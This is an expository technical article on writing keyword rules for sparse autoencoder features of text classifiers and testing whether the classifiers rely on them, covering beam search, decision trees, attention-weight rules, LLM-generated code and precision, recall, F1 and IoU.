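# Turning sparse autoencoder features into keyword rules and testing whether a text classifier uses them

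## Text classifiers, sparse features and keyword rules

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. News sites use classifiers to sort articles by topic, forums to screen comments for abuse, and help desks to find messages that need an answer today. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision just by reading its weights. Researchers have therefore tried using a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the classifier's internal state into a long list of simpler signals called features. Many features respond to particular words, which can be written as a keyword rule such as "the message contains *asap*". A rule can describe a feature accurately and predict the label well even if the classifier's decision doesn't depend on those words,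 so showing that the classifier uses them takes several separate tests.

### The classifier as a function

The classifier is a function $f$ that takes a text $x$ and returns $K$ probabilities, one per label, which add up to 1. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability. The classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, so $K$ is 4. For a report on a cup final, $f$ might return 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. This classifier is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers still build on.

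Inside, the model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. This vector is the token's activation; in the news classifier it has 768 entries. Every layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, and the end of the network turns the last ones into probabilities. So it is possible to cut the network in two at any layer $\ell$, as Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, do:

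$$f = f_{\geq \ell} \circ f_{<\ell}$$

The lower part, $f_{<\ell}$, turns text into activations, and the upper part, $f_{\geq \ell}$, turns activations into probabilities. An experimenter can change the text and run both parts, or keep the text, change the activations at the cut, and run only the upper part.

### The sparse autoencoder

A single entry of an activation vector usually has no single meaning, because the network packs many ideas into few numbers. A sparse autoencoder spreads the same information over a much longer vector in which nearly all entries are zero. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition that a dataset may span a great many concepts while any one text contains very few.

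Let $h$ be the activation of one token. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the entries of $z$ are zero or positive. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which is linear and tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

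$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ penalises poor reconstruction. The other term adds up the entries of $z$ and pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives this version. A common alternative, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the $K$ largest entries of $z$ for each token (this $K$ is unrelated to the number of labels). Kerrigan and colleagues used TopK on the news classifier, with 6,144 entries in $z$ and 8 of them active on any token.

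A feature is one entry $z_i$ together with its column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix. Because the decoder is linear, the reconstruction is a sum, $\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, in which each feature contributes its direction multiplied by its activation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that reading and writing are different operations. The encoder weights do the reading, determining which activations switch a feature on, and the decoder direction does the writing, determining what the feature then adds for later layers to use. Their experiments concern models that generate text, but the algebra is the same for a classifier. A keyword rule describes which texts switch a feature on, so even an accurate rule doesn't describe what the feature adds for later layers.

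The loss also doesn't use labels. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, but Le Bail and colleagues point out that a classifier's later layers may discard some directions of it as useless for the decision. A good feature may therefore describe a direction that the classifier doesn't use.

### From tokens to one yes or no per text

The classifier labels whole texts, whereas features have an activation on every token. To compare the two, one needs a single yes or no per text. The usual convention is that feature $i$ fires on a text if its activation exceeds a threshold $\theta$ on at least one token $t$:

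$$\text{feature } i \text{ fires on } x \iff \max_t z_i(t) > \theta$$

Kerrigan and colleagues set $\theta = 0$, so any activation counts. This is simple but lets in noise. One of their features activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle, but it also activates weakly on the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. A stricter threshold would drop such cases. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topic models from features, sets each feature's threshold at the 80th percentile of its nonzero activations, so only the top fifth count.

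Other conventions change what it means for a feature to fire. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) add up a feature's activations over all tokens and count it as firing if the sum exceeds 1. Twenty tokens at 0.1 each make the feature fire, while one token at 0.9 does not, so features fire more easily on longer texts. Le Bail and colleagues avoid this problem by training the autoencoder on one token per text. For BERT, this is a special marker whose vector collects information from the whole sentence and feeds the final decision. With only one activation per text, this method can't show which word switched a feature on.

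Padding tokens can also cause errors. Models process texts in batches and add these tokens to the shorter texts, so a feature that is active on padding will appear to fire on a text for reasons unrelated to its words. Kerrigan and colleagues list ignoring padding tokens as one improvement their analysis needs.

### What a keyword rule is

A keyword rule is a boolean expression over words and phrases. It uses AND, OR and NOT to join tests, each of which is true if a particular word or phrase occurs in the text. A phrase occurs only if its words appear next to each other and in order. The rule matches the text if the whole expression is true.

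The tests need word boundaries, so that a match begins and ends at the edge of a word. Otherwise "right away" matches "the screen is too bright away from the window", and "no" matches "know". The tests also need to handle capitals and punctuation, which is easy to get wrong. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model, not a sparse autoencoder, to propose surface patterns as one-line Python expressions. The classifiers were trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. The paper prints the code of ten rules. The negation rule splits the sentence at its spaces and compares the pieces with a list of words such as "never" and "not", without lower-casing them or stripping punctuation, so it misses "Never" at the start of a sentence and "never," before a comma. Another rule strips punctuation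 from the keyword instead of the sentence, which has no effect. Both rules passed review by a second language model, which was meant to check each expression against its output on sample texts.

The effect on the overall counts is probably small. It could matter more in a test that edits the text, because an edit that only moved "never" directly next to a comma would count as removing it.

A rule run as code gives the same answer every time and needs no judge. With a description like "expresses time pressure", a person or a language model has to decide text by text, and two judges may disagree. Code can check a million texts with very little computation. Ravuru and Srivastava use the same rule to count how often a pattern occurs with a label, to confirm that an edit has removed the pattern, and to sort the training texts into groups.

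Ravuru and Srivastava concede that their rules cannot capture cues of topic, style or meaning. How much this matters depends on the feature. Han and colleagues, who probe features of text-generating models by writing test sentences for them, found some that are almost keyword rules. One responds to the exact word "terrestrial". Another responds to the ending of "can't" but showed no activation on "won't" or "don't", although an earlier automatic description had linked it to English negative contractions in general. But a feature of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, responds to locks in program code and not to "He turned the lock on the door", so the keyword "lock" alone would match far too much. A feature can also be closer to a keyword rule than it first appears. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that looked like a sign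 of step-by-step reasoning and interprets it as a detector of vocabulary such as "cube", "category" and "accurately", equally active on plain descriptions of objects that use those words.

An analyst who already suspects that a classifier relies on a particular word can test that word without an autoencoder. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which detectors built on sparse autoencoder features did no better than detectors built directly on the model's activations. They argue that sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. For keyword rules, an autoencoder is therefore useful for suggesting words that an analyst would not have thought to try.

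### An example: urgent support messages

Suppose a company has 1,000 support messages, and its staff have labelled 300 of them urgent. A classifier returns a probability of "urgent" for each message. A sparse autoencoder on one of its layers has a feature that fires on 120 of the messages, mostly on tokens in phrases like "asap". An analyst looks at these messages and writes the rule

("asap" OR "right away") AND NOT "no rush"

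which matches 130 messages. (All these numbers are invented.) With word boundaries, and ignoring capitals, the rule works like this:

| Message | "asap" OR "right away" | "no rush" | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Please call me ASAP. | true | false | matches |
| The site is down, I need someone right away! | true | false | matches |
| Send the invoice asap, but no rush if you're busy. | true | true | does not match |
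| Nobody can log in and we open in ten minutes. | false | false | does not match |

The message about the login is as urgent as any of the others, but the rule does not match it because the rule only checks for particular words. The totals of 120 and 130 also don't show how many messages are in both groups. In principle, the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 120 messages, and precision and recall measure it.

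### Four claims about one rule

A sentence such as "the classifier uses *asap* to detect urgency" can run together four claims:

- The rule fits the feature: it matches the messages on which the feature fires.
- The rule is associated with the label: the messages it matches are urgent more often, or less often, than the rest.
- The classifier relies on the words: its probability of "urgent" changes when someone changes the words in the rule and holds the rest of the message as fixed as possible.
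- The change passes through the feature: the edit moves the probability because it moves this feature's activation.

Each can hold while the next one fails.

A keyword rule can easily fit a feature without being associated with the label, because the autoencoder is trained without the labels. Suppose another feature fires on exactly the 100 messages that contain the word "invoice". The rule "invoice" then fits that feature perfectly. If 30 of those messages are urgent, the rate is 30%, the same as in the whole set, so the rule carries no information about urgency.

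Ravuru and Srivastava report a real case of association without reliance. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design with more pre-training, on the same MNLI data. Every rule therefore had the same statistical link to the label for both models, and a table of words and labels would have been identical. They then used a language model to remove each rule's pattern from sentences while keeping the meaning. For three of the rules linked to contradiction, removal lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" in all three training runs. RoBERTa's shifts stayed under the study's cut-off of 3 percentage points, with confidence intervals that included zero. In the support example, customers who write "asap" may also tend to report that something is down. A classifier that responds only to "down" would keep its prediction after someone deleted "asap".

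Suppose the classifier does rely on the word, and deleting "asap" from a message lowers the probability of "urgent" from 0.90 to 0.55. The analyst restores the word, sets the feature's activation to zero at the cut, runs the upper part of the network, and gets 0.88. Nearly all of the word's influence must then reach the output by some other route, perhaps through another feature that also responds to "asap", or through the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Measurements by Le Bail and colleagues suggest that this mismatch between a word's effect and a feature's effect is common. With a standard sparse autoencoder on BERT classifiers, zeroing one active feature changed the predicted label in about 2% of cases, averaged over four datasets; on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was 16%. However, a label can stay the same while its probability changes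 a good deal, and they did not edit any words, so the figures don't show a text where the classifier relies on a word but not through the feature. They do mean that a feature can be active on a text, and have a rule that fits it, without the predicted label depending on that feature.

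## Writing a boolean rule for a feature

An analyst could write the rule for the support messages, ("asap" OR "right away") AND NOT "no rush", by hand after reading examples, but a mechanical search can also produce it. The analyst first runs the model over a set of texts and records which ones make the feature fire. The search ranks words by how well each one alone separates those texts from the rest. It then joins words with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the combinations that agree best with the feature, and drops redundant parts. Finally, the analyst runs the rule on texts that were not used in the search.

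### Two rounds of a beam search

Take the 1,000 messages again, on 120 of which the feature fires, and split them into two halves with 60 firing messages each. The search uses only the first half. It needs a score for agreement, and a common choice is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{texts where the rule matches and the feature fires}}{\text{texts where the rule matches, the feature fires, or both}}$$

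The score is 1 if the rule and the feature pick out the same texts and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose the feature fires on 60 messages in the first half, "asap" occurs in 46, and 34 messages have both. Then 60 + 46 − 34 = 72 messages have at least one of the two, and the score is 34/72, or 0.47.

A real vocabulary has too many possible formulas to try them all. A beam search keeps only the few best formulas after each round (the beam) and extends each by one term. In this example, the beam holds two formulas, there are five candidate words and phrases, and the counts are again invented. The table leaves out most of the low-scoring formulas.

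| Round | Formula | Matches | Matches and fires | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | "asap" | 46 | 34 | **0.47** |
| Start | "right away" | 27 | 19 | **0.28** |
| Start | "down" | 50 | 18 | 0.20 |
| Start | "please" | 150 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Start | "no rush" | 15 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | "asap" OR "right away" | 73 | 53 | **0.66** |
| 1 | "asap" AND NOT "no rush" | 39 | 33 | **0.50** |
| 1 | "asap" OR "down" | 86 | 44 | 0.43 |
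| 2 | ("asap" OR "right away") AND NOT "no rush" | 64 | 52 | **0.72** |
| 2 | ("asap" AND NOT "no rush") OR "right away" | 66 | 52 | **0.70** |
| 2 | ("asap" OR "right away") OR "down" | 107 | 58 | 0.53 |

The phrase "no rush" scores lowest of the single terms but is still part of the best rule. The feature almost never fires on messages that contain it, so the phrase is useless as a rule on its own. It helps only by excluding messages that "asap" and "right away" wrongly match. An analyst who kept only the terms with the best individual scores would have dropped it.

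It is also easy to miss when reading examples. The feature doesn't fire on 440 messages in this half, and only 8 of those combine "no rush" with "asap" or "right away". A random sample of 60 non-firing messages would contain about one of them. So it helps to look for texts that the current rule matches but the feature doesn't fire on.

The winning rule matches 66 messages in the other half, 48 of which make the feature fire, and the IoU drops to 0.62. Some drop is normal because the search picked whichever rule happened to suit the first half.

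At least four published methods offer ways to write a rule like this. None of the four main studies below wrote keyword rules for sparse autoencoder features of a text classifier, but each covers part of the task, and I expect most of the techniques to work here with adjustments.

### Searching over logical forms

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) ran a larger version of the search above on single neurons, which are individual entries of an activation vector. For one neuron in an image classifier, the best one-word label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

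Mu and Andreas's text experiment used a classifier for SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. The first sentence of a pair is the premise, and the second is the hypothesis, which the premise may entail or contradict. They ran the classifier on about 10,000 pairs and studied the 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer. They counted a neuron as firing on a pair if its activation was above zero, and excluded neurons that fired on fewer than 500 pairs.

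The beam search built rules from tests for the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags, with separate tests for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more tests checked whether the two sentences shared more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. The search kept ten formulas at each step and could combine tests using AND, OR and NOT. It also had an operator called NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with an OR over the five words closest to it in meaning, according to a standard set of word vectors.

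Many of the formulas look like shortcuts. Neuron 870 fires mainly when "man" occurs in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and its weight pushes the prediction towards contradiction. Neuron 15 fires when the hypothesis contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" and the premise lacks "sits". Neuron 99 fires when the sentences share more than three quarters of their words, and it pushes the prediction towards entailment.

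However, the scores are low. The five-term formula for neuron 870 has an IoU of 0.123, so of the pairs where the formula matches or the neuron fires, only about one in eight has both. The formula describes only part of what the neuron does. Scores rose with formula length, even past 30 terms, but a formula that long is hard to understand quickly.

A high score can be uninformative too. Mu and Andreas report an IoU of 0.586 for neuron 473, whose behaviour they label "unclear". Most sentence pairs satisfy its formula, which requires a noun in the premise and excludes three words from the hypothesis. A neuron that fires very often will overlap heavily with any rule that matches nearly everything.

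They also compared each neuron's score with the classifier's accuracy on the pairs where that neuron fired. The better a rule described the neuron, the less accurate the classifier was (a correlation of −0.60). In the image classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. They think this is because inference between sentences needs more than word tests, so a neuron that word tests describe well is probably a shortcut. That seems right to me for this task, but it wouldn't apply to tasks like spotting spam, where individual words can be good evidence.

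A beam search may miss the best formula, a problem that *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses. For example, a feature might fire only on messages with both "call" and "today". Each word is common and scores badly alone, so the beam may exclude both, and the search would then never try the pair. Checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations, according to the same paper. For keyword rules, adding frequent word pairs to the list of starting terms takes little compute and can help prevent such misses.

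### Reading a rule off a decision tree

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests in which each answer determines the next test. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees to describe neurons in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained each tree to predict a neuron's activation from facts about the board: whether each of the 64 squares was empty or held the player's or the opponent's piece, which square was played last, and which pieces the last move flipped.

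Turning a tree into a rule takes three steps:

1. Mark each endpoint of the tree as "on" or "off". For trees that predict a number, Singh and colleagues used Otsu's method, which picks the cut that leaves the least variation within the two groups. They also trained trees on a yes-or-no target, where "on" meant more than a tenth of the neuron's maximum activation.
2. Follow every path from the top of the tree to an "on" endpoint and join the tests along it with AND.
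3. Join the paths with OR.

For the urgency feature, a tree might test for "asap" first. If the word is there, the tree tests for "no rush", and the endpoint is "on" if that phrase is absent. If "asap" is missing, the tree tests for "right away" and then again for "no rush". Writing $A$ for "asap", $R$ for "right away" and $N$ for "no rush", the two "on" paths give

$$(A \land \lnot N) \lor (\lnot A \land R \land \lnot N)$$

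The $\lnot A$ in the second bracket comes only from the route through the tree. Dropping it doesn't change which messages match, because a message with "asap" and without "no rush" already matches the first bracket. The rule then simplifies to $(A \lor R) \land \lnot N$, the same as before. Singh and colleagues had to simplify their rules in a similar way. If a path ruled out "the opponent's" and then "empty" for a square, the square had to be the player's own, so they replaced the two negative tests with the positive one.

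The trees were four tests deep and were trained on 6,000 games. In layer 5, they explained at least 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons, and they beat two simpler methods, sparse linear regression and the classic rule learner RIPPER. When Singh and colleagues replaced groups of well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network's accuracy on legal moves stayed high, whereas removing the neurons made it drop sharply. So for these neurons, the rules captured much of the information that the rest of the network uses.

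This method is easier to apply to Othello than to text, because a few hundred facts describe the board completely, while text has tens of thousands of words, most of them rare. Singh and colleagues required at least 50 training examples at every endpoint. With that minimum, a tree trained on the first half of the support messages could never isolate "right away", which occurs in only 27 of them. A minimum of five or ten would allow it, but the tree would also pick up more words that match the feature by chance. Singh and colleagues also point out that the depth limit restricts which rules a tree can represent, since a tree with four levels cannot represent an AND of five conditions.

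### Reading rules from attention weights

Searches and trees both treat the network as a black box and look at which texts switch the feature on. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, instead read candidate rules from the weights. They worked on GPT-2 small, a text-generating model, and described sparse autoencoder features of its attention heads. An attention head is the component that moves information between tokens. At position $t$ it computes a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

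$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_V x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of token $i$ before the head. The attention $a_{t,i}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$, and these weights add up to 1. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed after training.

Friedman and colleagues used one sparse autoencoder to split the inputs $x_i$ into features with directions $d$, and trained another on the output of each head. Let $u$ be the encoder direction of one output feature, the one that needs a rule. Two numbers then describe how input features affect it:

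$$\text{value-score}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attn-score}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k$$

The value score measures how much input feature $k$ increases the output feature's activation when the head attends to it. The attention score measures how much $k$, at an earlier token, increases the attention that token gets from a later token with feature $q$. If both are high, the output feature should fire when $k$ is followed by $q$, with anything in between, which is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature in the first layer has "If" as its best $k$, with a value score of 0.139, and "then" as its best $q$, with an attention score of 0.132. Its top examples fit the rule, since they are sentences of the form "If …, then".

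The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, which makes about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 input features $k$ with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 input features $q$ with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first ranking uses the product of the two scores. The second multiplies each pair's attention score by a variable set to 1 and measures, on a small set of texts, how fast the output feature's activation would change if that variable changed. The final description is an OR over the top-ranked pairs.

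To test a description, they used it to predict whether the output feature was active at a given position, then measured precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rule predicts). Recall rose as they added pairs. Ranking pairs by gradient reached high recall with fewer pairs than ranking them by the product of scores, but with somewhat lower precision. They judge that around 100 pairs describe a majority of features well. The rules generally matched the features less well in higher layers, where they also needed more terms.

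The precision figures are probably too high. The positive examples were the texts with the highest activations, and the negative examples were random texts where the feature was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample rarely includes texts that resemble the positive examples but don't activate the feature. In the support messages, this would be like testing the rule "asap" without any message that contains "asap" but also says "no rush".

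They found many cases of this kind in the weights and call them absence rules. One feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" has occurred. The token "com" attends more strongly to "twitter" (0.097) than to "://" (0.079), and "twitter" has a value score of −0.007, against 0.119 for "://". Because the negative score is so small, most of the suppression must come from attention weights adding up to 1, which means that attention to "twitter" leaves less for "://".

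For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues looked for such a distractor, an input feature that draws attention away and has a negative value score. In the first layer, they found one for more than a quarter of features according to the paper's abstract, and for more than a third according to its introduction. Distractors became more common in higher layers. Depending on the layer, 5% to 25% of the texts with the skip-gram pattern also contained the distractor. To test the effect, they put distractor words in front of texts that activate first-layer features, and the average activation fell further with each added copy.

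A list of top-activating texts will rarely reveal a NOT term, because texts containing that term activate the feature weakly or not at all and so don't make the list. This is a good reason to look at the weights.

A third type is the counting rule. Since an attention head averages over many tokens, an output feature can depend on how often something occurs. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A strict keyword rule can't express this, but code that counts words can.

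The method has practical limits for a text classifier. Input features correspond directly to tokens only in the first layer, so a pair of features translates into a pair of words only there. In later layers, $k$ and $q$ need their own descriptions, and the method leaves out the layers between attention heads that process each token separately. A skip-gram also depends on order, so the rule "if" AND "then", which ignores order, is looser than the skip-gram. BERT attends in both directions, whereas GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, so a search on BERT would have to allow either order.

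### Having a language model write the code

The fourth route is to give a language model the texts and ask it for a rule as program code. Ravuru and Srivastava did this in UNMASK, which works from raw text without a sparse autoencoder. They gave GPT-4o batches of 40 training examples without their labels and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch, each with an English description and a one-line Python expression.

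The expressions often needed repair. The pipeline ran each one on the examples it was based on, then passed the description, the code and the results to a different model, Qwen3-32B, which judged whether the code matched the description. If it did not, GPT-4o used the feedback to rewrite the expression. The pipeline allowed up to two such rounds, then discarded any expression that Python could not parse.

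For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 sentence pairs. Removing duplicates and near-identical descriptions left 395, and 301 of those passed the review. Merging rules that had similar wording and matched mostly the same texts left 172, and statistical tests against the labels narrowed these to ten. Six of the ten are keyword rules, and the other four measure word overlap or length.

The choice of model does not seem to matter much, as long as the model is strong. The smaller GPT-4o-mini often wrote malformed expressions in early trials. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, proposed 597 patterns from the same data, including nine of the ten that GPT-4o's run had ended with.

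To adapt this route to a sparse autoencoder feature, the prompt should show texts on which the feature fires next to similar texts on which it doesn't. It should also drop UNMASK's requirement that patterns be irrelevant to the task, because a feature may well fire on words that are central to the task.

A feature also comes with a record of the right answers, which UNMASK lacked. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, show how to use such a record. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict from the text alone where an attention head attends. They scored each program against the head's real attention with a variant of IoU, so they didn't need a second model to judge whether the code was right. They then showed Claude the cases with the best and worst scores, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on held-out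 texts.

In their results, the best program in the collection for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads was one the model had written for a different head, and swapping in these programs raised the average IoU by 0.15. This suggests that an analyst with rules for several hundred features may find better ones by scoring every rule against every feature, which takes very little compute once the rules are code.

### Code instead of a judge

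A rule run as code needs no judge, and Ravuru and Srivastava measured how often a language model in that role would be wrong. They used ten made-up conditions for which code gives the correct answer by definition, with 99 samples per condition. The figures are the percentage of cases in which each model agreed with the code:

| Kind of condition | Qwen3-32B | Gemini Flash | Gemini Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
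| Simple, e.g. one keyword | 99.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Compound, with AND or NOT | 84.8 | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Part of a word or whole word | 96.0 | 91.2 | 87.5 |
| Counts, e.g. more than two commas | 99.0 | 90.9 | 80.3 |

The models did worst on compound conditions, and most useful keyword rules are compound. A judge with Qwen3-32B's error rate would get about 150 of the 1,000 support messages wrong, more than the 130 the rule matches. Newer models would probably do better.

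A formal notation also makes duplicate features easier to spot. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes features of language models in a structured language with a limited set of building blocks. For two features with the same behaviour, the English descriptions were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while the structured descriptions were identical. Overall, the structured descriptions were shorter than the English ones and about as accurate.

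### When the code misses its description

Code does exactly what it says, which may differ from what its description says. UNMASK's rule 101 for IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, is supposed to find "favorite" or "favorites" together with a negation. The second half of the printed expression is

```python
any(neg in text for neg in ['not', 'no', 'terrible', 'worst', 'bad'])
```

In Python, `in` matches characters anywhere in a text, including inside words, so "know", "now" and "enough" all count as "no", and "another" counts as "not". The reviews average 231 tokens, and few texts of that length contain none of these. The rule is therefore close to a plain test for "favorite". That would also explain why 84% of the reviews it matches are positive, as one would expect for "favorite" but not for "favorite" with a negation.

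The MNLI rules have the opposite problem. All six keyword rules split the sentence at spaces, and four of them miss "never" before a comma, as the negation rule does. The mistake comes from GPT-4o's prompt, which included a warning that `in` matches parts of words and a recommendation to split at spaces to match whole words.

Other errors are in the logic. Rule 160 is described as finding contradictory absolute terms across the two sentences, but its code returns true when exactly one of them contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". "He left early" followed by "He never left" therefore matches, although the first sentence has no absolute term. Rule 91 is meant to find premises that state that something exists, but accepts any premise containing the word "is".

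All of these passed the review. The reviewing model saw each rule's output only on the batch of examples behind it, and if no example in the batch had a comma after "never", nothing in the output looked wrong. A short list of invented test sentences would catch most such errors: the keyword with a capital, before a comma, at the end of the text, and inside a longer word. For the support rule, this code passes all four:

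```python
import re

def has(phrase, text):
    pattern = r'\b' + re.escape(phrase) + r'\b'
    return re.search(pattern, text, re.IGNORECASE) is not None

def rule(text):
    return (has('asap', text) or has('right away', text)) and not has('no rush', text)
```

`\b` marks the edge of a word. Some of UNMASK's other rules for film reviews use it correctly, so GPT-4o could write such code but did so inconsistently. Even this version misses "a.s.a.p." and "right away" when it is split across two lines.

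### What keyword rules cannot express

Some features, like the one for "terrestrial", are almost keyword rules already and are quick to turn into code. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) lists descriptions of sparse autoencoder units for posts from internet newsgroups. One reads "Contains the phrase 'same problem'". Another covers a 1990s debate about encryption and gives "Clipper", "key escrow" and "Skipjack" as terms to look for.

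The same list has a unit for discussions of yeast infections, often in connection with antibiotics and probiotics. A rule with "yeast", "Candida" and "Lactobacillus" would find many of these posts, but it would also match posts about baking and miss posts that describe the symptoms without naming the illness. The news classifier of Kerrigan and colleagues has a feature for sports statistics, which no fixed list of words covers because they are mostly numbers. Code that looks for patterns of digits would also pick up share prices and election results. For topics like these, a word list is approximate, and its errors depend on what else is in the dataset.

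Tone is even harder to capture with keywords. "Great, the site is down again" and "Great, the site is up again" differ by one word, but only the first is sarcastic. A feature that fires on sarcasm or impatience may have few or no keywords, and a search will then return whatever words happened to be common in the sample's sarcastic or impatient messages.

Keyword rules also ignore how distant parts of a text relate to each other. NOT applies to the whole message, so the support rule rejects "No rush on the invoice, but the server is down and we need it back asap", even though "no rush" refers only to the invoice. The rule also accepts a message that quotes an earlier one ("You told me to reply asap, which I did last week"). Requiring two words to occur within, say, five words of each other would fix some of these cases, but no fixed distance will always match a phrase to the right request.

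When a search finds no good rule, it is hard to know why. Ravuru and Srivastava had this problem when they ran their pipeline on RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people had preferred or rejected. In one part of the collection, none of 95 candidate rules separated the two groups. They note that there may have been no surface pattern, or there may have been one their rules couldn't express. With a sparse autoencoder feature, the analyst can at least read the texts on which it fires.

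## How closely a rule matches its feature

The search for the support rule kept the formulas with the highest intersection over union. This score combines two kinds of mistake: texts that contain the words but don't make the feature fire, and texts that make it fire without containing the words. An analyst who wants to repair a rule needs to count the two separately.

### Four scores for one rule

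The rule matched 130 support messages, 64 in one half of the data and 66 in the other, and the feature fired on 100 of them (52 and 48). Suppose the analyst then makes the code more tolerant, so that "a.s.a.p." counts as "asap" and a hyphen or a line break counts as a space. The rule now matches four more messages on which the feature fires. It also drops four on which the feature doesn't fire, because they contain "no-rush", which now counts as the excluded phrase "no rush". The rule still matches 130 messages, but the feature now fires on 104 of them.

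| | Feature fires | Feature doesn't fire | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule matches | 104 | 26 | 130 |
| Rule doesn't match | 16 | 854 | 870 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is again the share of the rule's matches on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the rule matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and IoU (intersection over union) is the score from the search:

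$$\text{precision} = \frac{104}{130} = 0.80, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{104}{120} = 0.87$$

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times 104}{130 + 120} = 0.83, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{104}{130 + 120 - 104} = 0.71$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A rule with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

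F1 and IoU always rank rules in the same order, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). But IoU is lower except at 0 and 1, so it's easy to misread a comparison between a paper that reports F1 and one that reports IoU. For example, the IoU of 0.123 that Mu and Andreas reported for neuron 870 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.22.

Accuracy is a poor measure here. The support rule agrees with the feature on 958 of 1,000 messages, but a rule that never matches would agree on 880.

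Reading the 26 false matches may suggest another term to exclude with NOT, and reading the 16 misses may suggest another word to add with OR. After changing the rule, the analyst needs to test it on fresh messages again.

### Samples that flatter a rule

A rule's precision depends on how common the feature is in the test sample. Many features fire on very few texts, so testing a rule on equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts can overstate its precision on ordinary text. Suppose a rule has a recall of 0.9 and matches 2% of the texts on which the feature doesn't fire (its false-positive rate). On 100 texts of each kind, it matches 90 firing texts and 2 non-firing texts, so its precision is 98%.

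Now take 10,000 texts as they come, with the feature firing on 1% of them. The rule matches 90 of the 100 firing texts and 198 of the other 9,900, and its precision is 90/288, or 31%. The rule and the feature are the same as before. If $r$ is the recall, $q$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of texts on which the feature fires, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

| Feature fires on | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
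| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of texts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 12% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

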